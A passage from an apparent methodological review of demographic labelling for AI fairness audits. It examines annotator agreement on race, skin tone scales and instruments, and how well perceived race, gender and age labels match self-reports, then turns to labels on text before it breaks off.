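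Human observers also agree most about Black people. Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues (2011), in *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, had at least two observers judge each of 1,919 orthodontic patients from Albuquerque, New Mexico. Kappa was 0.98 for African Americans, 0.92 for European Americans, 0.89 for Asian Americans, 0.87 for Hispanic Americans and 0.85 for Native Americans. Nobody had picked these patients for a face dataset, so narrow datasets can't be the only reason for high agreement on Black faces. But only about 50 of the patients were African American, and the study doesn't report people of East African descent separately, so we can't use it to test the gap between Gambians and Ethiopians.

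White people were the second most consistent group for Edgar's observers and the least consistent for Khan and Fu's classifiers. The ranking seems to depend on who else is in the photographs, which answers are available and who or what is judging. High agreement on a category is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype, since it could mean that its members are easy to tell apart from the other groups. The Ethiopian result is more convincing, because the same classifiers with the same four options agreed much less about one African group than about another. But it is based on 95 photographs across the two groups, judged by classifiers rather than people. Human annotators could check it fairly cheaply by labeling a larger set of Ethiopian and Gambian faces.

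### Clothes, names and the annotator's background

Annotators often see more than a face, and clothing can affect which race people perceive. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) blended White and Black faces in 13 steps and showed them in either a business suit or a janitor's uniform. Participants had to classify each face as White or Black. In two experiments, the janitor's uniform raised the odds of the answer "Black" by about 20% and 30%. For a face called Black half the time with a suit, this would mean about 55% or 56% of the time with the uniform. Clothes mattered most when the face was ambiguous. Even when participants chose the answer that the clothes did not favour, their mouse movements tended to drift towards the other answer on the way.

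The shift is small, but it matches the stereotypes that many auditors look for. Suppose an auditor tests whether a model describes Black people as poorer. If annotators are more likely to label people in cheap clothes as Black, the labels themselves will help produce that pattern. Cropping out the background, as Garcia and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because a picture of a whole person still shows the clothes.

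Names are an even stronger cue. Edgar's observers saw each patient's name and address as well as photographs, and most often agreed that the name was informative for Asian and Hispanic Americans. For African Americans they relied more on facial features and hair. Crowd workers who label scraped faces don't see names, so they probably can't reach kappas as high as Edgar's for some groups. Edgar and colleagues also cite research by Noymer, Penner and Saperstein, who compared the race on death certificates with what the next of kin reported. The odds that an official recorded someone as Native American were 2.9 times higher if the person had died of cirrhosis, a disease many people associate with alcohol.

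There is less direct evidence on how annotators' own backgrounds affect their race labels. In *Shades of Race*, Feliciano (2016) studied how observers classified photographs posted by White, Black, Latino and multiracial online daters. Khan and Fu cite it as evidence that people's own identity affects how they classify others. *The Development of White-Asian Categorization* reports that White adults rated faces as somewhat more Asian than Asian adults did, but notes that the samples were small.

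Other judgements of faces also vary with the annotator. For *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) recruited 98 people, evenly divided among seven ethnic groups, to rate portraits. Raters from different groups gave different estimates of income, competence and status. The ethnicity and sex of the person in the portrait also affected the ratings, mostly in the same way across rater groups. A more diverse team of annotators would help with the differences between groups but do little about the biases they share.

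Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, asked workers in India and the United States to describe each of 597 standardised portraits in ten words or short phrases. Indian and American workers mentioned race or a related trait such as nationality at similar rates, in 38% and 41% of descriptions respectively. Both groups mentioned gender much more often, in 68% and 74%. When a race question is compulsory, annotators must answer it for every face, including the many for which they might not have thought race worth mentioning.

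For gender labels, the main danger may be that images give annotators too little information. In *Converging Evidence of Ubiquitous Male Bias in Human Sex Perception*, people judged whether a hand belonged to a man or a woman. When they could see colour and shading, they mistook women for men about as often as men for women. When those cues were removed or they had less time to look, they leaned towards "male". The observer's race made no overall difference. Faces are easier to judge than hands, but if the same bias affects judgements of small or blurred figures in web photographs, annotators will label some women as men and still agree with one another.

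Age labels are easier to correct, because researchers can sometimes find out how old people were. *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (2020) describes a face recognition competition whose organisers compared each annotator's guesses with known ages for some of the images. They adjusted all of that annotator's guesses with the formula k × guess + q, choosing k and q to fit the known ages. An annotator who guessed 44 for people of 40 and 66 for people of 60 would get a k of about 0.91 and a q of zero. Race labels have no numerical scale, so this method can't correct them.

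### What a majority vote hides

In Garcia's data, at least two workers agreed on the ethnicity of 90.1% of people. A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was, though, and more than four in ten of those majorities were two to one. Two-to-one votes made up about half of the majorities for age and only about 7% for gender.

The rejected face from the study of synthetic voices shows how much a label can depend on who happens to vote. If we drew three of its 29 voters at random, the majority label would be Hispanic 58% of the time and White 37% of the time, with no majority in the remaining 5%. All three would agree about one time in five, so even a unanimous vote of three doesn't guarantee that most other people would see the face the same way.

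A majority vote can also hide which annotators were outvoted. Most of Garcia's workers were American. If every worker had labelled the same number of people and the assignments had been random, Americans would have cast at least two of the three votes for 83% of the people in the photographs. If Indian workers tended to see some faces differently, they would usually have been outvoted, and the final labels would not show the difference between countries.

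Some people don't belong in a single category. Edgar's observers could choose more than one race, and the high kappas above cover only the 1,521 patients for whom both observers chose exactly one. When at least one observer chose more than one, agreement fell to 66%. Three workers who each have to pick one race might split two to one on such a patient, and a reader would take the minority vote for a mistake.

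Garcia and colleagues avoid much of this loss by publishing the individual votes alongside the majority labels, and anonymised information about the workers' age, gender, nationality and skin tone. Users of the data can see which votes were close and check whether workers from different countries voted differently.

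## Is skin tone a more reliable label than race?

Garcia's workers agreed less about skin tone (kappa 0.24) than about ethnicity (0.41), although many researchers have switched from race to skin tone because they believe it is more objective. But this kind of kappa is a harsh measure for an ordered scale, because it penalises labels one tone apart as much as labels at opposite ends of the scale.

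The argument for using skin tone is that it directly affects the pixels a vision system processes, whereas the system has no access to a person's ancestry or the race they report on a census. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race partly because racial categories vary between countries, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two image generators, gives a similar reason. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) adds that people of different races can look alike, so splitting results by race may reveal little about what a model responds to.

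### Three ways to measure skin tone

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders. It had four types, all meant for white patients, and he added two for darker skin in 1988. The scale classifies patients by how they burn and tan. Type I always burns and never tans, while type VI never burns. An annotator can't learn how someone burns or tans from a photograph. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* that labels based on photographs, including those in Gender Shades, are not Fitzpatrick types.

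The Monk scale has ten tones, which annotators see as flat patches of colour or shaded spheres. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed it to cover darker skin better and to separate skin tone from race, and Google released it in 2022. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) say in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* that there is no public account of how he chose the ten colours.

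The individual typology angle, or ITA, needs no annotator. Software averages the colour of the skin pixels and converts it to three numbers: L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a\* runs from green to red, and b\* runs from blue to yellow. The angle in degrees is

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

A larger ITA means lighter skin. If L\* is 65 and b\* is 15, the ITA is arctan(1), or 45 degrees. If the same person steps into the shade, and L\* falls to 50 while b\* stays the same, the ITA drops to 0 degrees. In the usual six-category version, this moves the person from "light" to "brown", skipping two categories.

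The formula leaves out a\*, so it doesn't account for redness, and Cook and colleagues see no theoretical basis for the fixed value of 50. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) note that the original categories came from more than 35,000 measurements, all of people of European ancestry.

### How much does the photograph matter?

Howard and colleagues measured the skin of 345 volunteers, 181 Black and 164 White, with a colorimeter, a handheld device that touches the skin and supplies its own light. They compared the readings with photographs of the same people taken by various cameras on different days, all under standard office lighting. On average, a person's lightest photograph had a lightness value (L\*) 38 or 39 points higher than their darkest, while the average difference between the Black and White volunteers was only 13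 points.

That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it uses the two most extreme of about 18 photographs per person. But the correlation between lightness in the photographs and the colorimeter readings was also poor, at 0.45. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers used one camera and corrected for lighting with a plain grey background. Scraped photographs rarely allow this correction, and their lighting varies much more than the lighting in this laboratory.

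*Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2026) tested ITA on 920 patches of healthy skin from clinical photographs. ITA categories matched dermatologists' Fitzpatrick labels for 22.9% of patches, whereas labelling every patch "type II" would have matched 51.3%. Some of the mismatch must arise because ITA measures colour, while Fitzpatrick type describes sensitivity to the sun. Weir and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating ITA from both close-up skin images and colorimeter readings of the same places on the body, and found almost no agreement between the two.

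Two instruments can give very different readings of the same person's skin tone. For *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the forehead skin tone of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device gave nearly the same result when they repeated a measurement, but one gave ITA values about 36 degrees lower than the other on average, so at least one of them is inaccurate. In the most extreme case, someone who reported having type I skin got a reading in the range for type VI. The devices ranked people in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.91, so either could separate lighter from darker participants within one study. But combining readings from the two, or applying a fixed cut-off to both, would put many people in the wrong group.

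### How well do annotators agree on skin tone?

People may label skin tone better than software that averages pixels, because they can allow for a shadow or a bright flash. But researchers often don't check how reliable these labels are. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the process in detail, analysed uncertainty in the labels and reported how many people had each tone. Gender Shades was among the other 41. Four of the papers used racial terms as skin tones, including one with the categories "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

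Barrett and colleagues then ran an experiment with 165 annotators in eight conditions, which varied the scale (Fitzpatrick or Monk), the order of the tones (lightest or darkest first) and the kind of image (portraits or medical pictures of skin conditions). Each annotator rated six images by marking a lower and an upper limit on a slider. This let the researchers measure both how unsure each annotator was and how much the annotators disagreed with one another.

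Annotators agreed more about the portraits than about the medical pictures. Seeing a face may help people judge skin tone, but it also gives clues to race, which may be partly why annotators agreed. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Putting the darkest tone first generally led annotators to mark narrower ranges, though not for medical pictures on the Fitzpatrick scale. This effect could be specific to the tool, which made everyone set the lower limit first.

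The choice of scale had no significant effect on agreement. However, annotators could mark any point on the slider, and the colour samples served only as guides, so the experiment did not quite test six options against ten. Annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect on their ratings either. But all of them lived in the United States, 78.2% were White, and only about 11 were Black, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

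Schumann and colleagues tested the Monk scale with a more varied group of annotators. Monk was a co-author, and most of the others worked at Google. Their 1,515 photographs, taken in good and bad lighting, show 19 people who together cover all ten tones. Monk approved the intended tone for each person. Five photographers in India and five in the United States judged a well-lit and a badly lit picture of 18 of these people. The median answer from the photographers in India was within one tone of Monk's for 89% of the people pictured, compared with 83% for the photographers in the United States.

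The two groups of photographers differed significantly on three of the 36 pictures. Chance alone could produce about two such results, so this is weak evidence of a regional difference. But two of the three pictures showed the same person, whom the Indian photographers tended to place at tones 3 to 5 and the Americans at 5 to 7.

The larger test used trained crowd workers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. Five workers in each country rated every picture. Schumann and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical ratings and has a maximum of 1. Across all the pictures of each person, the ICC within countries ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, and it stayed above 0.8 in every country even for badly lit pictures. The median of all the workers' answers was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people.

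Such a good match is possible despite the systematic differences between countries because a margin of one tone either way covers three of the ten tones, and taking the median across countries cancels out some of their differences. Suppose Monk places someone at tone 5, and so do most workers in Hungary, but most workers in Ghana choose 6. Both countries count as matching Monk, but an audit comparing tones 1 to 5 with tones 6 to 10 would put this person in a different group depending on where it hired its annotators. The study is good evidence that a mixed crowd can sort people into broadly lighter and darker groups, but weaker evidence that workers from one country can make finer distinctions. Monk's answers are also an expert's judgement of how people look, not instrument readings.

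For difficult pictures, Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten annotators, two in each of five regions. They spent about $780,000 on crowd labels, including labels for 86,809 faces in web photographs. Because of the cost, many auditors will probably keep using three annotators.

### Why agreement figures vary so much

The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people shown, so it depends on who is in the pictures as well as on how careful the annotators are. Suppose annotators are equally likely to choose the right tone, one step too light or one step too dark. If the people are spread evenly over all ten tones, the ICC will be about 0.93. If they are spread evenly over tones 3 to 5, the same annotators will have an ICC of 0.5, even though their error rate hasn't changed.

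In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 1,000 people, 100 for each Monk tone. The intraclass correlation was 0.94, but annotators chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time. They were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. These labels would be fine for comparing tones 1 to 3 with tones 8 to 10, but poor for comparing tone 5 with tone 6.

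Agreement was much lower in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, where Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) had three annotators rate 90 hospital patients. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can count near misses as partial agreement, was 0.41 on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. Nearly half the patients were White, and the most common self-rating was Monk tone 4, so a narrow range of tones may partly explain the low agreement. It probably isn't the full explanation, because Schumann's crowd workers had ICCs of about 0.9 on web photographs that also showed mostly lighter-skinned people. Those workers could see the whole picture, including the lighting, while Cu's annotators rated separate images of foreheads and cheeks.

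### Does race affect skin tone labels?

Cook and colleagues showed about 1,500 volunteers photographs of eight people, four Black and four White, whose skin they had measured with a colorimeter. The volunteers partly corrected for differences between the three cameras, which is an advantage over simple pixel measurements. But the races of both the person shown and the rater affected the skin tone ratings, even after the researchers allowed for measured skin colour. Eight faces are too few to say how large this effect usually is. The result fits with earlier work by Levin and Banaji, which Cook and colleagues cite, showing that perceived race changes how light a greyscale face looks.

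Matias and colleagues gave their annotators a ten-page protocol that told them not to infer skin tone from race. The instruction is sensible, but it may not stop perceived race from influencing annotators' ratings without their noticing. Switching from race labels to skin tone labels may therefore remove less racial judgement than auditors expect.

Race can predict skin tone better than Fitzpatrick skin type does. Among Howard's volunteers, self-reported race explained 72% of the variation in measured lightness, while self-reported Fitzpatrick type explained only 48%. Everyone in this comparison was Black or White, and the two groups overlapped little in lightness, so race would probably predict lightness less well in a sample with many Latino or South Asian people.

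Because the two are so closely related, errors in measuring skin tone can make race look like the cause of a gap. Howard and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated face recognition scores that depended on gender, age and measured skin lightness, but not on race. They drew 1,000 random samples from their volunteers and let a standard statistical procedure choose which factors to include in a model of the scores. These are the percentages of models that included lightness and race:

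| Source of the lightness values | Included lightness | Included race |
|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter | 97.2 | 16.5 |
| Photographs from various cameras and days | 29.2 | 99.6 |

Skin lightness had an effect and race had none, but when lightness was measured from the photographs, nearly every model included race and most left out lightness. The procedure selected self-reported race because it indicated real skin lightness better than the noisy photographs did. An auditor with real scores could not see this mistake in the results.

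### What can skin tone replace?

Skin tone is the better label when the suspected problem is how much light the skin reflects, for example when a camera underexposes darker faces and a detector then misses them. It can also show variation that a race label hides. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) measures both skin tone and race, and finds that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produces relatively varied skin tones within racial groups.

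An audit's results may also depend on which skin tone scale it uses. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on 587 images of harmless skin lesions, and its risk scores differed more between distant Monk tones than between distant Fitzpatrick types. They suggest that the Monk scale may be better at revealing unequal performance. However, they had only 27 images for Monk tone 8 and 11 for tone 9, and the statistic they used tends to be larger in small groups even when there is no real difference.

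Skin tone can't replace race when a model responds to other features associated with race, such as face shape, hair or clothing. Suppose a vision-language model tends to describe East Asian people as good at maths. Many East Asian and White people have similar skin tones, so an auditor who groups photographs only by tone will mix the two groups and could miss the stereotype.

Howard and colleagues describe one study in which face recognition software confused different African American people with one another more often than it did White people, and skin tone did not explain the difference. In another, software more often failed to match two pictures of the same African American person, and low skin reflectance explained this better than race did. But the first study estimated skin tone from the photographs. Howard's simulation suggests that such estimates can hide a real effect of skin tone,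 so the first study doesn't rule out such an effect.

Skin tone also has its own social effects. Schumann and colleagues cite research linking it to wages, education and health within minority groups in the United States. A model could learn to treat darker-skinned Black people worse than lighter-skinned ones, and an auditor would need both labels to distinguish this from a gap between races. FHIBE makes such comparisons possible because it records ancestry and skin tone separately. But the groups soon become small. When Xiang and colleagues divided the images by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone together, the median group had nine images.

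## How often do perceived labels match what people say about themselves?

Annotators can all agree on a label that the person in the photograph would reject. To find out how often this happens, researchers need both the annotator's label and the person's own answer. Sociologists and health researchers have collected both for race, in one case for nearly a million people. There is less evidence on gender and age, and much of it comes from tests of software.

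### Race in photographs

Feliciano's study of online daters is the closest match to how annotators label scraped photographs. In 2011 she sampled Match.com profiles of people who described themselves as White, Black or Latino, alone or in combination with other races. Twenty-nine undergraduates then judged the race of 4,676 daters from their photographs and were told to ignore the rest of the profile. At least seven students judged each dater, and a race chosen by 60% or more of them became the perceived label.

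The students' labels matched the self-descriptions of 98% of the daters who identified only as Black, 93% of those who identified only as White, and just over 80% of those who identified only as Latino. The students labelled 5% of the Latino daters White and 3% Black, and disagreed or chose "other" for the remaining 11%.

The labels matched much less often for multiracial daters. The students could choose "other" and write in a mixture, but they labelled 59% of the daters who identified as Black and White, and 74% of those who identified as Black and Latino, as only Black. Labels varied more for daters who identified as White and Latino, of whom 48% were labelled Latino, 22% were labelled White, and 30% were labelled "other" or had no agreed label.

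Mismatches were also more common among people whose skin tone was unusual for their group. Feliciano's statistical model predicts that the students would label more than 90% of self-identified White daters White, but only 63% of those with medium skin. But the same students also rated skin tone, so the race they perceived may have influenced those ratings.

These match rates may be higher than an auditor should expect. The sample had no daters who identified only as Asian, Middle Eastern or Native American, so the students had fewer groups to confuse. People also choose how to present themselves in dating photographs, and their choices may include cues to their racial identity.

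The Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits for psychology research, removes most of those cues. Its main set has 597 people who each identified with a single race: 197 Black, 183 White, 109 Asian and 108 Latino. For *Race Signaling Features* (Ma, Koltai and colleagues, 2018), online raters were told each person's group and scored how typical of that group the person looked, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.48 for Black faces, 3.44 for White, 3.02 for Asian and 2.82 for Latino. The Latino average includes 41 extra portraits.

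Strangers are probably more likely to mislabel people who look atypical of their group, though typicality scores don't measure how often labels match self-reports. The researchers also took 17 measurements of each face, such as nose shape and skin lightness. Together these explained about 70% of the variation in typicality among Asian faces and 63% among Black faces, but only 24% among Latino faces. Raters agreed closely about which Latino faces looked typical, so they were responding to cues that the measurements mostly missed.

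Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020) added portraits of 88 people with mixed racial ancestry to the Chicago Face Database. Each of 499 online raters judged the race of ten faces and could answer "biracial or multiracial". On average, only 10% of a face's raters chose that answer, while 26% chose Latino, 21% Black, 21% Asian and 19% White.

Most of the 88 people had reported some Asian and European ancestry, so many of the "Latino" answers were probably wrong. Ma and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people often judged computer-made blends of non-Hispanic Black and White faces to be Hispanic.

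Adding a "multiracial" option to an annotation task would therefore identify few of these people. If 10% of annotators would call a face multiracial, at least two out of three will do so only about 3% of the time. Letting annotators answer in their own words doesn't seem to help much either. *How Do Multiracial and Monoracial People Categorize Multiracial Faces?* reports that Asian, White and multiracial raters all tended to describe Asian-White faces as Asian, White or Hispanic, although multiracial raters recognised the faces as multiracial more often than the other raters did.

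### Race in person

People who meet someone can also hear them speak and may learn their name, so we might expect their labels to match more often. Staff in the US Department of Veterans Affairs healthcare system recorded patients' race by observation until 2003, when the department began asking patients. In *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* (2006), Sohn, Zhang and colleagues compared the two records for 966,152 patients and found that they matched for 95.1%.

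That figure is so high mainly because 94% of the patients identified as White or African American. Staff had recorded only 32% of American Indians and Alaska Natives correctly, and had recorded 58% as White. They had recorded 35% of Asians and Pacific Islanders correctly, and 47% as White. The comparison also leaves out 7,347 patients who chose more than one race.

An auditor also needs to know what share of the people given a label identify that way. Of the patients whom staff recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, 87% identified that way. An auditor who used this label would be studying mostly the right people, but would miss about two-thirds of those who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander. Of the patients recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native, only 48% identified that way, so just over half of the people in the audit's "American Indian" group would not belong there.

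Even someone who knows a person may record their race differently from how the person or their family reports it. *Race Identification Agreement across Multiple Respondent Types* compares how children, caregivers and caseworkers reported the child's race in a US child welfare survey. When the child or the caregiver reported that the child was at least part American Indian, more than half of the caseworkers recorded the child as White only.

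The race that observers record for the same person can also change over time. *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) used a survey that followed 12,686 young Americans from 1979. Interviewers recorded each respondent as black, white or other at the end of almost every interview until 1998. From one survey to the next, the label changed for 6% of respondents, and 20% had at least one change over the whole period. Of those whose label changed, 30% had five or more discrepant labels, so the changes seem to be more than occasional errors.

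Saperstein and Penner do not report how often the interviewers' labels matched self-identification, but the changes in labels give a rough lower limit on mismatches. If someone's identity stays the same, at least one of two different labels must be a mismatch, so a 6% change rate implies that at least 3% of the labels were mismatched on average. The real rate could be much higher, because a repeated mismatch doesn't count as a change. Feliciano cites an earlier study by Saperstein in which observers' labels matched self-identification for more than 97% of people who identified as Black or White, but only 50% of those who identified as "other".

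Some mismatches persist even when the observer has heard the person's own answer. The interviewers asked respondents about their origins before recording a race in 1979, but not in 1980. Their labels conflicted with the 1979 answers about equally often in both years. The interviewers may have relied on appearance anyway, or they may have had trouble fitting 28 possible origins into three races.

Respondents who lost their jobs were also more likely to be seen as black afterwards, and those who married were more likely to be seen as white. Their own racial identification shifted in the same directions. Other sociologists have questioned how much of this change is real rather than measurement error. In *Beyond the Looking Glass* (2014), Saperstein and Penner conclude that most changes fit the theory that people adjust their identity to match how others see them. Self-reports can therefore change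 too, and may not be the right standard for every audit.

### How people think others see them

Another way to compare the two is to ask people how others usually classify them. This is cheap and covers everyday life as well as one photograph, but it relies on people knowing what strangers think. *Socially-assigned race and health*, a review of such research, gives results from a large US health survey. The table compares them with Feliciano's results and those from the veterans' records. It shows the percentage of each self-identified group whose perceived label matched:

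| Self-identified group | Students judging dating photographs (Feliciano) | Staff recording patients (Sohn and colleagues) | People reporting how others see them (*Socially-assigned race and health*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93 | 98 | 98 |
| Black | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Latino or Hispanic | Just over 80 | 86 | 63 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Not studied | 35 | Not given |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Not studied | 32 | Not given |

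All three methods give high match rates for White and Black people and lower ones for Latinos. In the health survey, 27% of Latinos said that others usually saw them as White, whereas Feliciano's students labelled only 5% of Latino daters White. The students attended a Californian university with many Latino students, so they may have been readier than people elsewhere to consider the label Latino.

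*Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* found much more mismatch in a survey of 23,010 prisoners, 30% of whom thought that others would describe their race differently from how they described it themselves. The share was 12% among White prisoners, 16% among Black prisoners, 63% among Latinos and 77% among American Indians. But nearly all the mismatched Black prisoners, and most of the mismatched Latinos, thought that others would see them as multiracial, a label that raters rarely choose for photographs. The prisoners may have misjudged how others see them, or the survey may have used "multiracial" for anyone who named two groups.

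Observers sometimes give people of mixed ancestry the majority label. *Investigating the Relationship between Socially-Assigned Ethnicity, Racial Discrimination and Health Advantage* reports on 12,488 people in New Zealand. Of those who identified as both Māori and European, 47% said that others usually saw them as European only, 32% as Māori only and 15% as both. By contrast, Feliciano's students labelled most daters who identified as both Black and White as Black. An auditor therefore can't assume that mislabelled multiracial people will all be assigned to the same group.

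### Gender

Interviewers recorded a different gender from one survey to the next for only 0.27% of respondents in Saperstein and Penner's data. By the same reasoning as for race, at least 0.14% of the labels were mismatched. Saperstein and Penner use the low rate of change to argue that interviewers ticking the wrong box can't explain most of the changes in recorded race.

The multiracial portraits in the Chicago Face Database offer a small test of human annotators judging gender from photographs. Of the 88 people, 26 (29.5%) were men, and the raters answered "male" 30.9% of the time on average. Mistakes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but the published averages also imply that two raters judging the same face would disagree only about 2% of the time, so few faces can have divided them.

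Neither source gives separate figures for transgender or non-binary people, and annotators could often mislabel them even when overall accuracy is high. For example, if 1% of the people in a dataset are transgender or non-binary, annotators who mislabel all of them but label everyone else correctly will still be right 99% of the time.

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial software from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 Instagram portraits whose owners had indicated their gender with a hashtag such as #woman, #transman or #nonbinary. On average, the software was right for about 98% of the women and men who had not used a transgender hashtag, 87% of the trans women and 70% of the trans men. It was wrong about every agender, genderqueer and non-binary person because it could answer only "male" or "female".

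Human annotators might label transgender people more or less accurately than these classifiers do. They will do just as badly as the classifiers on non-binary people when the form has only two options, as in FairFace and UTKFace. MIAP and FACET allow other answers, but if an annotator marks a non-binary person's appearance as masculine or feminine, the label will still differ from the person's identity.

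### Age

Unlike race and gender, age can be checked against a birth date. Researchers call the age calculated from that date the actual or real age, and the average of many people's guesses the apparent age. *Apparent and Real Age Estimation in Still Images* (Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues, 2017) describes APPA-REAL, a dataset that gives both ages for 7,591 photographs. The apparent ages come from about 250,000 guesses, or more than 30 per photograph.

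Averaging many guesses makes the apparent age more reliable, but doesn't bring it closer to the person's actual age. Suppose a man of 52 looks 45, and individual guesses typically miss 45 by six years in either direction. The average of three guesses will typically be about 3.5 years from 45, and the average of 36 guesses about one year. Adding annotators would therefore make the auditor more confident in an estimate of 45, which is seven years below the man's actual age.

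Errors of this size matter when a dataset uses age bands. If people spread evenly in age from 30 to 39 all look five years younger than they are, annotators who judge their appearance perfectly will still put half of them in the "20–29" band. The errors are worse for an audit if they affect some groups more than others, and there is evidence that they do.

*Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated in current AI technology* (Ganel, Sofer and Goodale, 2022) compared people's guesses of age with those of leading age-estimation software. People overestimated the age of smiling faces compared with neutral ones and were less accurate for older adults. The software made the same kinds of error, but larger, and its accuracy also fell more for women's faces. So if the women in a dataset smile more than the men, their age labels will tend to be too high relative to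 the men's, especially if software assigned them.

*NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings of age-estimation systems in tests by the US standards agency shift with demographics and image resolution. An auditor who picks the top-ranked system could therefore get worse labels for a particular dataset than a lower-ranked system would give.

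### Posed portraits and ordinary photographs

The Chicago Face Database figures come from posed portraits with studio lighting, a neutral expression and a direct view of the face. Annotators of scraped photographs often have less information. Feliciano's students couldn't judge the shape of the nose in 25% of cases, largely because of the camera angle. They couldn't judge hair type in 17%, because the daters were bald, wore hats or had very short hair. Many faces in web photographs are also far smaller than those in dating profiles.

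But posed portraits leave out clothing and surroundings, which sometimes show how people see themselves. A trans woman whose gender strangers often misread from her face might be easier to recognise as a woman in a photograph she has chosen, with her usual clothes and hairstyle. Ordinary photographs probably produce more mismatches overall, but a fair test would show annotators the same people in both kinds of picture.

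Haliburton and colleagues built a small set of portraits that could help test annotators' labels against self-reports. They wanted to repeat an earlier study of annotator bias, which had relied on perceived labels because it used FairFace. They recruited 56 people, four of each sex from each of seven ethnic groups, who submitted passport-style photographs and reported their own ethnicity, sex and age.

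Most of the earlier findings held up with self-reported labels, but the sex of the person in the portrait now affected every rating, which it had not done before. FairFace's labels might have hidden this effect, but the new study also used different faces and raters.

The raters in this study did not guess anyone's ethnicity, sex or age, so the study provides no match rates. Other researchers can request the portraits and ask annotators for those guesses. The results would be rough because each ethnic group has only eight people, so one person whom every annotator mislabels would lower the group's match rate by 12.5 percentage points.

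## How are demographic labels assigned to text?

It is often unclear whom a demographic label on a text describes, though this is usually clear for a photograph. Suppose a White woman in her thirties writes a prompt to test a chatbot: "My name is Tyrone, and my grandmother has had chest pains since Monday." She chose the name to signal that the user is a Black man. Annotators could correctly label the sentence "elderly woman", "White woman" or "Black man", depending on whether the auditor wants to know about the person mentioned, the writer or the user she invented.

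Confusing labels for who a text is about with labels for who wrote it changes what an audit's results mean. For example, software that filters out abusive comments might be too strict with comments about Black people but fair to comments by Black people, or the reverse.

### The person mentioned

Civil Comments is a collection of about 1.8 million comments from news sites, which researchers use to test software that detects toxic (rude or disrespectful) comments. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had crowd workers label 450,000 of these comments for identity. The workers answered questions such as "What races or ethnicities are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a fixed list of groups. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), the published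 score is the share of workers who chose a group, so a comment for which seven out of ten workers chose "Black" scores 0.7 for that group.

Workers can recognise references that a keyword search would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god". But Borkan and colleagues selected some of the comments with models trained on earlier identity labels, so that workers would see enough mentions of each group. The sample therefore wasn't random, and it probably underrepresents comments that refer to a group in ways those models missed.

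The labels describe the people a comment is about. If someone writes that Black voters wait too long at polling stations, the correct label is "Black", regardless of the writer's race. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) uses the same labels as an example but describes them as recording "disclosure" of personal identity, so a reader could easily conclude that the commenters had revealed their own race.

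Borkan and colleagues used the workers' labels to test two versions of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. They also tested both on simple sentences made from templates, where nobody has to guess which group a sentence mentions. The first version often rated harmless template sentences containing the word "homosexual" as toxic. It gave them a lower toxicity score than toxic sentences without the word only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The later version did so 91% of the time. On real comments with workers' labels, both versions showed more bias, and the bias varied more between groups. Noise in the labels could explain some of this, but real comments also mention groups in many more ways than templates do.

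Pronouns are an easier source of gender labels. Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019, is a collection of online biographies for testing whether software predicts people's occupations equally well for women and men. It takes gender from the pronouns, so "She teaches chemistry in Leeds" counts as female. Many people write their own biographies in the third person, which makes the pronoun close to a self-report. Employers or journalists write others, and the text doesn't show who chose the pronoun. A rule based only on "he" and "she" also can't label someone who uses "they".

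### Guessing who wrote a text

In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014), Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues made an online game in which players guessed the sex and age of 200 Dutch Twitter users. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets by each user, with names changed and links removed. They made 41,989 usable guesses, or about 210 per user.

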